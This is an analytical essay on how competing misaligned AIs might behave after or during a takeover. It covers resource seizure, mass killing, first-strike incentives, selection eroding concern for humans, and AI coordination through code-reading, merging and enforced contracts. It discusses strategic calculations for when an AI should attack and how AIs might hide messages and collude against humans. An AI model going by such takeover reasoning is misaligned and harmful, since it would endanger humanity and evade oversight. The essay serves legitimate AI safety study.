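An AI could also grow faster by seizing human power stations, factories and land. How much this would help depends on the size of its own industry. An AI with a tenth of the human economy's capacity would become eleven times as large by taking over all of it, which equals about three and a half months of growth if the AI doubles monthly. Once the AI is a hundred times as large as the human economy, seizing everything people have would add only about ten hours of growth at the same rate.

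So the greatest danger to people early on, when AIs are still fairly weak, is AIs seizing their resources, and later it is heat. An AI that took over the power supply might cause famine without having any factories large enough to warm the planet, and it would have a reason to take the supply before its rival did. A much richer AI might still take people's resources even if it no longer needed them much, because the ten hours it would gain are worth about half a percent of its share against one equal rival.

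An AI might also kill people to weaken an enemy that still relies on human engineers and soldiers. This reason would mostly disappear once robots did the work.

### Deaths during takeover attempts

AIs could kill many people before any AI has won. Christiano says a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats. It might also have no way to make sure humans aren't dangerous except by killing them. He sees this as another case of conflict between near equals, in which a little more speed or resources, which would hardly matter to a secure ruler, can decide who wins.

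Redwood Research's essay similarly argues that more people are likely to die if the AIs are weaker, because a weak AI has more trouble securing a high chance of victory without killing. An AI that has won only partial control might kill most people to protect its position. But killing can also backfire, because the AI may need human allies for a while and an attack could provoke a response it isn't yet ready for.

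A commenter on the essay thinks that near-extinction would help almost any misaligned AI that isn't strong enough to ignore humanity. On this view, what matters is how powerful the leading AI is, not how many AIs there are. Greenblatt replies that even if killing humans wouldn't help a particular rogue AI, it is more likely to help at least one if there are many in different situations.

Both can be right, depending on how often mass killing is useful. If mass killing helps nearly every AI, one AI is enough to cause it. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being in a position where it helps, ten AIs give a 65 percent chance that at least one is. Similar training makes AIs' values alike, but not their situations. Two copies of one model could have very different reasons to attack if one can use a country's computers and the other expects its developer to shut it down tomorrow.

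Greenblatt also argues that an AI that would benefit from killing 30 percent of people might not benefit from killing 90 percent. He observes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and thinks this partly applies to AIs. Two commenters object that human coup leaders usually want people left to rule, while an AI has no such need. Greenblatt replies that rulers of mineral-rich countries don't need many citizens either, but avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for taking power.

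Another commenter fears that starting a nuclear war might be the easiest way for an AI to take over, as long as enough robots and industry survived for it to rebuild. Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He expects fewer than a billion people to die in the attacks, and doesn't see a strong argument that the cold and famine afterwards would kill far more. The commenter agreed that their estimate of those later deaths was probably out of date.

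Failed attacks are more likely to cause mass death than extinction. If each attack killed a tenth of the people still alive, five would kill about 41 percent, and even twenty would leave nearly a billion survivors. But those survivors might have no working economy and would be less able to resist the next AI. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first thought that a war between AIs and humans was unlikely to kill more than 99 percent of people, but later called this unclear.

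### Pressure to strike first

Rivalry can make AIs attack before they are ready. A misaligned AI with no rivals can wait until it is almost certain to win, and by then it may be strong enough to take over without killing many people. If it has rivals, waiting gives them time to act. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay points out that a risky plan becomes more attractive to an AI when another AI could launch its own coup at any moment. The same would be true of obedient AIs that serve different human masters.

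To see how the number of rivals matters, suppose an AI has a probability $p_{\text{now}}$ of winning if it attacks today and $p_{\text{later}}$ if it waits $m$ months. Each of its $n-1$ rivals has a chance $h$ of attacking in any given month, and any such attack ends the AI's own hopes. It does better to attack today if

$$p_{\text{now}} > p_{\text{later}}\,(1-h)^{(n-1)m}.$$

Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 60 percent chance if it attacks in six months, and each of its rivals has a 10 percent chance of attacking in any month. Waiting gives it a 32 percent chance of victory with one rival, 17 percent with two, and 9 percent with three. With three rivals, it should therefore attack now, even though it will probably fail.

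The rivals can do the same calculation. If they expect an early attack, they have more reason to attack early themselves. If this raised each rival's monthly chance of attacking to 30 percent, a single rival would be enough to make the AI strike at once. Several AIs could therefore attempt takeovers that none of them would have risked without rivals, and most of these attempts would fail, possibly killing many people.

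The misaligned AIs in the AI Futures Project's scenario are under this kind of pressure. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could gather more weapons if they waited, but they expect their rival Elara-3 to pull far ahead because America has much more computer hardware. So they try to push human governments into war even though their chance of taking over is still only 10 percent. They would rather risk destruction for a chance to control whole galaxies than survive and eventually become irrelevant. They turn to bargaining after the United States responds to an attack with restraint.

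The scenario's events are invented, so they aren't evidence that real AIs would behave this way. A more cautious AI might prefer a small but safe position to a 10 percent chance of ruling everything. But if there are many AIs, a single reckless or desperate one could start a war.

### If one AI wins quickly

Soares doesn't expect the long struggles that Christiano's argument seems to require. If one AI can fairly easily gain a decisive advantage, it will soon defeat the others, and there won't be much of a race.

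A quick victory would remove much of the danger from heat. If AIs double their industry every month, a two-month war allows only two doublings, and warming Earth by 6 °C would take about nine from today's energy use. The winner would therefore take over while the planet was still livable, and it could then wait for people while giving up almost nothing.

But humans would also lose the benefit of having several AIs, since human survival would depend on whether the one winner cared about people. Soares expects that it wouldn't, so a short war doesn't make him more hopeful that humans would survive.

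Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think long wars among AIs could also threaten humanity, even if many of the AIs were aligned. A war that killed 1 percent of the remaining people each month would kill about 2 percent of humanity in two months and about 70 percent in ten years. Strong defenses would make it safer for an AI to pause, but they could also make a war last longer.

A commenter on Soares's post thinks going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than six months. The commenter still considers it plausible, though not more than 80 percent likely, that several groups will compete, but doesn't expect the competition to help people keep power. The commenter compares the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else.

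## Whether selection among AIs would remove concern for humans

An AI that cares about people could keep most of its share of resources through a race and still leave no descendants that care. A race is dangerous because an AI can lose so much by pausing once. Selection, meaning the spread of AIs whose traits help them gain resources and build successors, could be dangerous even if sparing people only ever took a small part of an AI's resources. AIs that use nothing on humans would grow slightly faster than those that use a little, and after enough generations there might be hardly any of the second kind left.

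### How concern could die out

Eli Tyre argued on LessWrong in September 2024 that selection among AIs will shape their values. AIs will build other AIs, some of which will care slightly more about humans than others do or be more cautious about creating successors. The AIs that are best at seizing resources, and most inclined to build successors with the same talent, will become more common. Tyre expects that after many generations, the AIs' collective values will be whatever helped their ancestors spread in the early days of superhuman AI.

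Tyre thinks humans have only had a break from this process, even though most of us have goals other than leaving as many descendants as possible. Selection already favors people who want children, and it would favor men who want hundreds of them through sperm donation, unless humanity collectively decides to do something different.

Wanting humans to live doesn't help an AI gain resources, and Tyre thinks competition would eliminate a tiny amount of concern especially easily. A society of AIs would therefore spare people out of slight concern only if the early AIs it descends from cared at least a little, and if AIs became good enough at coordinating to stop selection before it had run for many generations. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate that well, because competing until everyone is worse off is fairly stupid, but many generations of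 selection might come first.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a longer version of the case in 2023. Natural selection needs individuals that differ, traits that pass between generations, and some traits that lead to more copies than others. AIs can meet these conditions without genes, because developers copy and build on the models that succeed. Hendrycks also doubted that the usual evolutionary sources of kindness would help humans, because kindness to relatives would lead an AI to favor other AIs like itself, and returning favors does little for humans who have none to offer.

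*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* applies similar reasoning to a much gentler start than an AI takeover. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives gradually and is somewhat nice, but nobody builds extremely strong safeguards early on. The post's guess is that most biological humans still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. At first, all the AIs can grow by using unclaimed resources. Once they have claimed the whole solar system, an AI can gain more only by taking it from someone else, and Earth is an obvious target. AIs also think fast, so many generations could pass during a one-year delay in adding safeguards.

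### How quickly a small cost adds up

Christiano's reply is that selection puts almost no pressure on small amounts of kindness. We can check this with a simple model. Suppose two lineages of AIs start out equal, and each would double in size every generation if it spent nothing on humans. One of them spends a share $c$ of everything it has on humans in each generation, so it grows by a factor of $2(1-c)$ instead of 2. After $t$ generations, its size relative to the other lineage is

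$$(1-c)^t,$$

which falls to one half after about $0.69/c$ generations.

The lineages can't keep doubling forever. Today's energy use would match the sun's whole output after about 44 doublings, and the output of every star in the 20 billion reachable galaxies after about 71 more, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

| Share spent on humans each generation | Generations until it is half its rival's size | Relative size after 44 generations | Relative size after 115 generations |
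|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 7 | 1% | 1 in 180,000 |
| a hundredth | 69 | 64% | 31% |
| a thousandth | 693 | 96% | 89% |
| a millionth | 693,000 | 99.996% | 99.99% |

A lineage that spends a hundredth of its resources on humans would still own nearly a quarter of everything when growth ends. One that spends a millionth would lose almost nothing. Even if each generation grew by only 1 percent, so that the same expansion took about 8,000 generations, a lineage that spends a millionth would end up less than 1 percent smaller than its rival.

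The burden in the model is also too large, because feeding and housing people takes a smaller fraction of an AI's resources as the AI grows. An AI would face steady selection pressure only if it kept devoting more resources to humans as it grew, for example by building them new worlds.

Tyre's argument does hold over a long enough time. After the AIs have claimed everything, they may go on replacing old machines and competing for territory. If each generation then lasted a century, a lineage that used a millionth of its resources on humans would take about 69 million years to shrink by half relative to its rival. In 10 billion years it would practically vanish. But that leaves a long time to reach an agreement, so considering only the resources used on humans, Christiano's reply seems right for anyone alive during the takeover.

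The strength of selection also depends on the number of AIs. As a rule of thumb in biology, chance matters more than selection when a trait's disadvantage is smaller than about one divided by the population size. With twenty AIs, that cutoff is 5 percent, so even if a lineage used 1 percent of its resources on humans, its survival would depend mostly on chance. With a trillion AIs, selection could act against a disadvantage of one in a million, but it would still take hundreds of thousands of generations to have much effect.

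Concern for humans would probably disappear even if AIs replaced one another at random. If one of twenty AIs cared about people, its concern would have a 95 percent chance of eventually disappearing and a 5 percent chance of spreading to all of them. Concern wouldn't be lost this way if each AI kept its own territory forever.

A shrinking lineage can still protect people for a long time if the other AIs accept payment. Suppose it starts with a tenth of all resources and is willing to give up a hundredth of what it has. If sparing humans meant the other AIs lost a billionth of all resources, the lineage could compensate them until its own share fell below a ten-millionth. If it spent a hundredth of its holdings on humans every generation, its share would take almost 1,400 generations to fall that far.

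Training is more likely than growth to select against kindness toward humans. AIs that train their own successors could choose training situations where kindness is a serious handicap, and Christiano accepts that enough such training would remove it.

### Gaining power first and helping people later

In the discussion under Tyre's answer, Greenblatt replied that selection should ultimately favor only caring mostly about long-run power. An AI with that priority can act as a ruthless competitor would until its position is secure, then devote a little of its resources to humans. Its $c$ is zero before that point, so it grows as fast as its rivals. Tyre also allows for this, at least for very patient AIs that can wait until they can make secure agreements.

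Another participant asked whether Greenblatt, as a product of evolution, mostly cared about long-run power. He guessed that he did, perhaps 98 percent, but he meant power for values like those he would hold after careful reflection, which many other people might share. An AI could likewise want power to serve its values, which could include a slight concern for people.

The participant objected that evolution often eliminates creatures that plan for the long run, since they have to survive the short run first. Greenblatt answered that an AI able to understand this argument would look after its short-term survival as well. He added that he was claiming only that such AIs wouldn't lose out. If selection went on forever, he would expect every AI to at least act as though it wanted only long-run power, and an AI that always acts that way never gets around to helping anyone.

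Carl Shulman made a related point in 2012, arguing that spreading happiness through space should be little harder than just spreading. Colonists who want to fill the stars with happy lives can first send out the next wave of spacecraft as quickly as anyone else, and then use the star they have reached for what they value. If the star is easy to defend, they lose very little by using it this way.

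Waiting works well for someone who wants happy lives to exist somewhere eventually, but not for the eight billion people already alive on a warming planet. If industry on Earth doubles every year, the planet could be dangerously warm after nine years, while an AI that waited until it had its share of the sun's output would wait about 44 years. Its help would come about 35 years late. If industry doubled every month, the AI would still be about three years too late to save them.

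The AI could do a small part of the work of preserving humans early and postpone the rest. It might scan people's brains, or store their DNA, and bring back some kind of humanity once it had resources to spare. Many people wouldn't count that as surviving. It could also build shelters during the expansion, but this would put it behind in a race, a one-time setback that it couldn't postpone.

An AI that postpones acting on its concern for humans also looks exactly like one that has none. This helps it avoid threats, but other AIs that care about humans can't identify it as a partner. Its concern also has to last through every successor it builds before it acts.

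### Other ways that caring could be a handicap

Greenblatt's reply resembles the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that agents with good values can copy their competitors' ways of gaining power, so their values don't put them at a disadvantage. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith 2025) examines where this might fail. Carlsmith separates such failures from competition that leaves everybody worse off, such as an arms race. Everyone in an arms race would like to stop, and he is optimistic that AIs with better technology could often agree to do so. But an agreement doesn't help much against a competitor that is happy with how things are going.

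His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources and grow as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted the galaxy for paperclips wouldn't do that and would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should, but the locust has no reason to agree.

A small advantage can matter far more at the frontier than it does in the growth model. On a journey of 10 billion years, ships that are 1 percent faster arrive about 100 million years before the others. If the first to arrive can hold a galaxy, a locust with the faster ships gets nearly all the distant galaxies rather than 1 percent more. A locust that started on Earth would presumably consume Earth as well.

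A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there's about an 80 percent chance that space warfare favors defenders, and so expects locusts to destroy only about 20 percent of the future's value if nobody restrains them. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him this. Another participant says the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, so an owner who wanted safety would have to build something less productive.

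Locusts may also be rare, at least at first. Carlsmith admits that it's slightly unfair to compare your values with whichever possible values would beat them. After a takeover, a caring AI has to compete only with the AIs that exist, and most of them would presumably want resources for some further purpose. But Carlsmith worries that competition pushes them all toward valuing growth for its own sake. An AI that starts to value growth this way may do a little better than one that sees growth as a means, and its successors may go further.

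Two of the other disadvantages on his list matter more for human survival. One is that agents with good values may need to protect frail biological humans, which gives their enemies something to attack. In the growth model, caring about humans then uses up what people eat plus whatever the AI uses to guard them or gives up in response to threats. An AI that never gives up more than a millionth of its resources in total can't lose much. But if its enemies can demand a millionth of what it has left every day, it loses a tenth of its resources in about 290 years.

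The other disadvantage is the effort of making sure that successors have the right values. An AI that doesn't mind what its successors want can build and copy them freely. If a more careful AI has to use 5 percent of its resources in each generation to check its successors, it falls to half its rival's size in about 14 generations, even if it spends nothing on humans. But any AI with plans for the future has the same problem, whether it wants to preserve people or make paperclips. Checking would therefore put AIs that care about humans at a disadvantage only against AIs that don't care what their successors want.

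Skipping the checks might be worse. If each new generation has a 1 percent chance of losing its concern for humans and never regains it, half of the lines of descent will have lost it after 69 generations. The calculation is the same as for spending a hundredth on humans, but generations can pass much faster than industry can double. After a year, about 59 percent of the lines would still care about humans if there were a new version every week, but fewer than 3 percent would if there were one every day. Careless copying could therefore remove a concern that takes almost none of an AI's resources, and I expect it would do so long before differences in growth did.

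Carlsmith's remedy for locusts is to restrict competition by banning the creation of such agents or limiting how fast anyone can reproduce, expand or build weapons. He also finds this frightening, because the same controls could produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. Most misaligned AIs would not want to lose everything to a locust, so a ban might be popular among them, but they would have much less reason to ban indifference to humans.

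### Whether competition can produce concern

Millidge disputes the premise that competition destroys values. He is responding partly to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes competitors sacrificing everything they care about to keep up. Millidge points out that human values arose from harsh competition. People who cooperated could defeat people who didn't, so our ancestors evolved affection for their allies and anger at cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideals such as justice and charity.

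Millidge is also more skeptical than many people that slack (resources or time an agent can spend on other aims without losing its position) lets good values survive. He thinks it mostly lets values drift at random, and that most random changes lead to something strange that nobody would want. This is a problem for the hope that a little kindness will last simply because it uses too few resources for selection to remove it.

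Competition doesn't have to make all competitors alike. Plankton are still enormously varied after ages in an ocean with few obvious niches. When one type becomes common, others evolve to counter it, which gives rare types an advantage. A similar advantage might protect an AI that cares about humans. If a rare kind of AI grew 2 percent faster because few rivals had learned to deal with it, it could devote 1 percent of its resources to humans and still gain ground. Its concern for humans would survive because it happened to come with an unusual strategy.

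Millidge lists several conditions for competition to produce cooperative values. The agents need roughly equal power, gains from working together, good communication, and a memory of who has behaved badly. They must also be unable to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them, because rules like "don't steal" are useful mainly to agents with that limitation. AIs could meet most of these conditions better than we do, though a superintelligence might not need the rules.

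Humans would meet hardly any of the conditions for cooperation after a takeover, because they would have far less power than the AIs and little to offer them. Commenters on Millidge's talk raise this objection. One compares AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but aren't worth caring about for their own sake, and doubts that the AIs' friendships would include humans. Another suggests looking at how humans, who are so cooperative with one another, have treated other animals. Even a participant who defends the talk concedes that widespread cooperation needn't involve humans.

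Another objection is that competition might produce AIs that cooperate without real affection. An AI might be friendly because it values friendship or because it has worked out that friendliness is useful. The second kind of friendliness could end once it stops being useful, as people drop habits that no longer help them. Selection may not favor real affection in AIs that are good at strategy, since they can act affectionate whenever it helps. Our ancestors evolved real affection partly because they couldn't do this.

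Greenblatt's critic on LessWrong was more hopeful because training with human feedback could give an AI a drive to be nice, much as evolution gave humans one. That's possible, but such a drive would come from humans rewarding it, and after a takeover humans would no longer choose which AIs get copied.

In January 2026 Millidge himself set out the pessimistic case more fully than in the talk. Even if AIs started out friendly to humans, expansionist ones could settle more of the universe because they would put all their effort into colonization, while friendly ones would spend some of theirs on humans. Values could also change as AIs learned from one another, and nearly any random change would take them further from what humans want. But he also expects weaker AIs to join forces against any that grows too strong, which could keep a few large powers in balance for a long time. Selection for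 faster growth would then be much weaker, because growing faster would attract enemies.

### How coordination could make AIs less kind

In Tyre's view, coordination among AIs would preserve whatever kindness was left. Someone in the same discussion suggested that it could do the opposite. Small leftover values are under little selection pressure, so some fraction of uncoordinated AIs might keep them by accident because nobody took the trouble to remove them. AIs that coordinate might examine their values more closely and remove the leftovers.

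Suppose each of 1,000 AIs independently has a 1 percent chance of keeping a little concern for people. The chance that at least one does is more than 99.995 percent. If they all agreed to replace themselves with copies of one trusted design, and chose it without considering whether it cared about humans, the chance that any concern survived would fall to about 1 percent.

Whether selection removed concern for humans would depend on how the AIs coordinated. AIs that merge into a single mind could combine their goals in proportion to their bargaining power. In an example from a commenter on Millidge's talk, a mind that wants paperclips absorbs a small one that wants staples, and the merged mind cares 99 percent about paperclips and 1 percent about staples. Millidge expects something like this, since an AI has no reason to join a mind that ignores its goals. If only one of a hundred equally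 powerful AIs cared about humans, and gave them a millionth of the weight in its goals, the merged mind would give them a hundred-millionth. That is still ten times the billionth that might keep Earth livable.

If the hundred AIs settled their common goals by majority vote instead, the one that cared about humans would be outvoted. Its concern could also be lost in a merger if it didn't think such a small part of its values was worth bargaining over. Selection on growth would take hundreds of thousands of generations to halve the relative size of a lineage that devoted a millionth of its resources to humans, but an AI rewriting its own goals could remove the concern in a single edit.

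## Whether AIs could agree to limits before humans die

A race is much less dangerous to humans if the AIs can agree to pause together and trust each other to do it. Each AI then loses so little that one that cares about people could compensate the others. People who expect AIs to spare humans therefore have to assume that the AIs can make such agreements in time, and those who expect a fatal race have to explain why very intelligent rivals would miss a deal that benefits all of them.

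### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Political scientists ask the same question about countries. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon modeled this puzzle in 1995, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies his model to a conflict between AIs and people.

The model also works for two AIs, A and B, that are dividing everything they can reach. If they fight, the winner gets all that the war doesn't destroy. Let $p$ be A's chance of winning and $d$ the fraction destroyed. Fighting then gets A $p(1-d)$ on average and B $(1-p)(1-d)$, so both prefer peace if A's share $x$ satisfies

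$$p(1-d) < x < 1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

If two AIs are equally strong and a war between them would destroy 20 percent of everything, both would do better with any deal that gives one of them between 40 and 60 percent and the other the rest.

The AIs may still fight if they disagree about who would win. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be each AI's estimate of its own chances. No division satisfies both if

$$p_A+p_B>\frac{1}{1-d}.$$

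If a war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, two AIs can still reach a deal when each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, but not when each thinks it has a 65 percent chance. If the war would destroy only 1 percent, a deal is already impossible when each puts its chances at 51 percent.

A war might destroy very little of what matters to AIs that want distant galaxies. At Ord's rate of loss, the winner of a ten-year war in the solar system would lose about two billionths of what it could eventually reach. If the AIs valued every additional galaxy equally, even a tiny disagreement about the odds of winning would leave them with no deal that both accept.

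Diminishing returns to resources would make peace much easier. Suppose each AI values resources by their square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. An AI with an even chance of winning a war would then accept any share above 25 percent, and two such AIs would both prefer any split between 25–75 and 75–25 to war. Diminishing returns are also a standard reason why an AI might spend a fixed share of its wealth on humans, so the AIs most likely to spare people may also be the easiest to make peace with.

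Lack of trust can prevent a deal even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose one AI, A, would win a war against another, B, nine times in ten. They could roll a ten-sided die with the same odds instead of fighting. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would cut B's chance of ending up with anything from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Promises are especially hard to trust when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are equally strong today, a war would destroy 20 percent of everything, and B is close to a breakthrough that would raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. A can expect 40 percent if it fights now. After the breakthrough, B could expect 72 percent from a war, so it would never leave A more than 28 percent. B may promise A half of everything, but it will later have a reason to break that promise, so A attacks now. If the breakthrough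 raised B's chance of winning only to 70 percent, A could keep up to 44 percent, and they might avoid a war.

### Which causes of war apply between AIs

Goldstein thinks that disagreement about the odds and shifts in power are both especially likely between AIs and humans. Some of his reasons don't apply between AIs. AIs wouldn't share people's tendency to assume that an AI can only be a docile tool, and they wouldn't have to guess how weapons designed for bodies work on computers. If they learned from similar data, they might also analyze evidence similarly and reach similar estimates.

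But AIs would still have no record of earlier wars among themselves to learn from, and an AI's abilities are hard to measure from outside. Each would also have a reason to bluff about its strength.

Shifts in power could be a bigger problem between AIs than between AIs and humans, because every AI is growing and any of them might suddenly pull ahead. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, which makes sudden ones the most dangerous. He also warns that some deals themselves shift power. Israel and Syria could hardly split the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage. AIs might have the same trouble dividing computer hardware or the best sites for solar power.

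He proposes limiting how fast AIs improve. A joint limit on growth would stabilize the balance of power among AIs and keep Earth cool, so they might adopt one even if they didn't care about humans. But it would have to cover research as well as factories, or one AI could still make a breakthrough while the limit was in force.

Goldstein's other worry is that AIs and humans would have no obvious places to stop once a war began. Countries at war often spare each other's civilians because each has civilians to protect. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

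Two AIs would both need data centers and power plants, so they might agree not to destroy them. That wouldn't necessarily protect people, because an AI could kill humans without risking retaliation unless its rival cared about them. People might benefit by accident if the AIs agreed not to attack data centers in cities.

One of Goldstein's proposals for preventing war is to build AIs with very different designs, so that they would find it hard to coordinate against us. But if they took over anyway, they would also find it hard to coordinate on a pause. After a takeover, humans would do best with AIs that reason alike but want different things.

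### Reading each other's code

AIs might be able to trust each other in a way countries can't, by inspecting the programs that make their decisions. For example, two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to pause for humans could each hand the decision to a program that can read the other program's code, with the instruction: "Pause if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise continue."

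If both AIs use this program, both pause. An AI that secretly prefers to race can swap in a different program, but its rival will see the change and race too, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. An equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). Two programs that ignore each other's code and always continue are therefore also in equilibrium.

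Requiring identical code is also fragile, since an extra space in one program would restart the race. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes less fragile designs. One kind of program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Another usually simulates the other program and responds to what it does, but occasionally cooperates without running the simulation, so that the two don't simulate each other forever.

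These designs have worked better in theory than in practice. In a 2013 tournament, programs could read each other's source code, but analyzing an opponent was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models read 239 short programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. At 88 percent, an AI reading five rivals' programs would judge all five correctly about half the time.

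Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each copy saw its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. Some copies were told to deceive when it helped. These copies wrote feints into their code but didn't score much better than their opponents, which is weak evidence that openness discourages cheating.

Today's models would probably score higher than those of 2025, but reading another AI is very different from reading a page of Python, because an AI's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* compares AIs coordinating by reading those numbers to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

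Even an AI that could read its rival's code perfectly would have to know that this code controlled the rival's factories and weapons, and that no second copy existed elsewhere. Software can copy itself and hide more easily than a person can, so an AI that broke a deal might be harder to punish.

### Merging into one trusted successor

AIs that can't trust each other's promises might build a new AI that they all trust and hand everything over to it. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this to the choice companies face between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to get everyone in the larger company to work toward its goals. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because two AIs could create a third to pursue both their goals.

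To do this, each AI would have to describe its goals precisely enough for the others to check. They would then agree how much weight each goal gets, build the successor while watching one another for sabotage, and give it control of their resources. With two AIs, the successor would try to maximize

$$U=w\,U_A+(1-w)\,U_B,$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ measure how well an outcome satisfies each AI's goals and $w$ is the weight on A's. After the handover, neither AI has to trust the other, because neither has anything left to fight with.

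Choosing the weights is hard because equal weights can leave one AI with nothing. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, each item counts equally, and a staple takes twice as much metal as a paperclip. A successor with equal weights would make only paperclips. B would foresee this and ask for a guaranteed share of the metal instead.

Human survival should be less vulnerable to this problem, because even a tiny weight on it could be enough. But if the AIs disagree about the future, they might agree to shift weight toward whichever one turns out to be right, and an AI that cares about humans could lose influence if its predictions are wrong.

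A more basic objection is that AIs may have no explicit goals to combine. If an AI's goals can't be easily separated from the rest of its neural network, it might not be able to state them any better than a person could state their own. Defenders of the idea reply that the AIs need only find the parts of their networks that encode their goals and train a successor on a mixture of them. They add that AIs whose goals are easy to separate would have an advantage, since they could merge with others.

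The AIs would also have to work out how to build a powerful AI that reliably has the goals they intend, which their developers failed to do. A superintelligence may well manage this, but the first AIs to take power might not be that capable.

### Deals with outside enforcement

AIs wouldn't need to merge if something could enforce ordinary contracts between them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how six language models behave with and without such enforcement. In one of its four games, a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. The models defected in all four games when they played once with no way to make a deal.

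The researchers then added four ways to help players cooperate. Players could meet repeatedly, see each other's past behavior, let a mediator choose for them, or sign contracts that moved points between them depending on what they did. A contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting then earns 1 point whatever the other player does, while cooperating earns 2, so even a completely selfish player cooperates.

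Contracts and mediators increased cooperation the most. Repeated play helped much less when the models kept changing partners. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, these aids led to more cooperation, even though such selection would normally favor defectors. This suggests that selection doesn't have to make AIs less likely to spare people if the AIs can enforce their agreements.

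But the experiment's software collected the payments, so no model could refuse to pay. The results show that selfish models will use a trustworthy enforcer if they have one. After a takeover, the AIs would have to build the enforcer themselves while each worried that another would control it.

### Agreeing before Earth gets too hot

If AIs reached an agreement only after all humans had died, they could still divide the galaxies fairly, but they could no longer save anyone. Since Greenblatt treats an uncoordinated race as an exception, he seems to expect that AIs would usually reach an agreement before their industry killed everyone. Redwood Research's essay doesn't explain how they would do so in time.

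If energy use doubles every month, the AIs have about nine months before industry produces enough heat to warm Earth by 6 °C. Agreeing one month late would roughly double the warming. The oceans take years to warm fully, so the temperature would lag somewhat behind the heat, but the AIs would also need time to move people or shut down factories.

Nine months may be a long time for AIs to negotiate. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate, and AIs that thought and talked a hundred times as fast as people could do that much negotiating in about a month. They couldn't speed up everything, though, because inspecting a rival's data centers and building a jointly trusted successor both take physical work.

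An agreement would be easier to reach because the AIs wouldn't have to settle everything at once. They could begin by capping the heat that each produces on Earth, and work out a merger or a division of space later. Such a cap should be fairly easy to check, because satellites can detect waste heat and an AI can count its rival's power stations without understanding its rival's mind.

The cap would still leave the AIs free to race in space, so it would benefit an AI with better rockets. The others might refuse the cap unless they received something in return, which an AI that cared about humans could offer.

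As AIs improve, their ability to make agreements will probably grow gradually, and so will their industry. For people alive at the time, the important thing is which grows faster. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the universe might eventually look much the same whether AIs or humans won, but adds that anyone worried about people alive now should perhaps be very worried about what happens before the situation stabilizes.

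### Agreements that leave humans out

AIs that are good at making agreements might agree to divide everything among themselves. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they would. The essay replies to people who hope to stay in control by playing misaligned AIs off against each other. These people reason that if AIs with different goals have no loyalty to one another, some of them should be willing to side with humans.

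The essay gives several reasons why this would fail. As AIs get better at reasoning, they might reason more alike, so each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating. They could also hide messages in ordinary text. They could promise each other a share in a jointly built successor, but humans who don't know how to check an AI's goals couldn't tell whether that successor would keep a promise to them. The AIs could teach humans how to check, but then they would just have to share the universe with one more party.

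The essay's main argument is that the powerful can talk to each other far more often, and with much better understanding, than they can talk to the weak. Its example is a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other by offering each of them help in return for protection. The powers hate each other, but they meet constantly. One uses the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, the other finds out and makes a better offer, and they eventually divide the territory between them.

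In one of many historical examples, European powers that had fought each other for centuries still divided up most of Africa. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. An African leader who expected the laws Europeans used among themselves to offer protection would have been mistaken.

A commenter on the essay instead compares the situation to the Second World War, when countries that cared at least partly about their citizens allied against countries that didn't. Partly aligned AIs might likewise ally around their shared concern for humanity, and the fully misaligned ones would then have to form their own alliance. This is a reasonable hope before a takeover. If misaligned AIs have already taken all the power, it applies only to whatever concern for people they still have.

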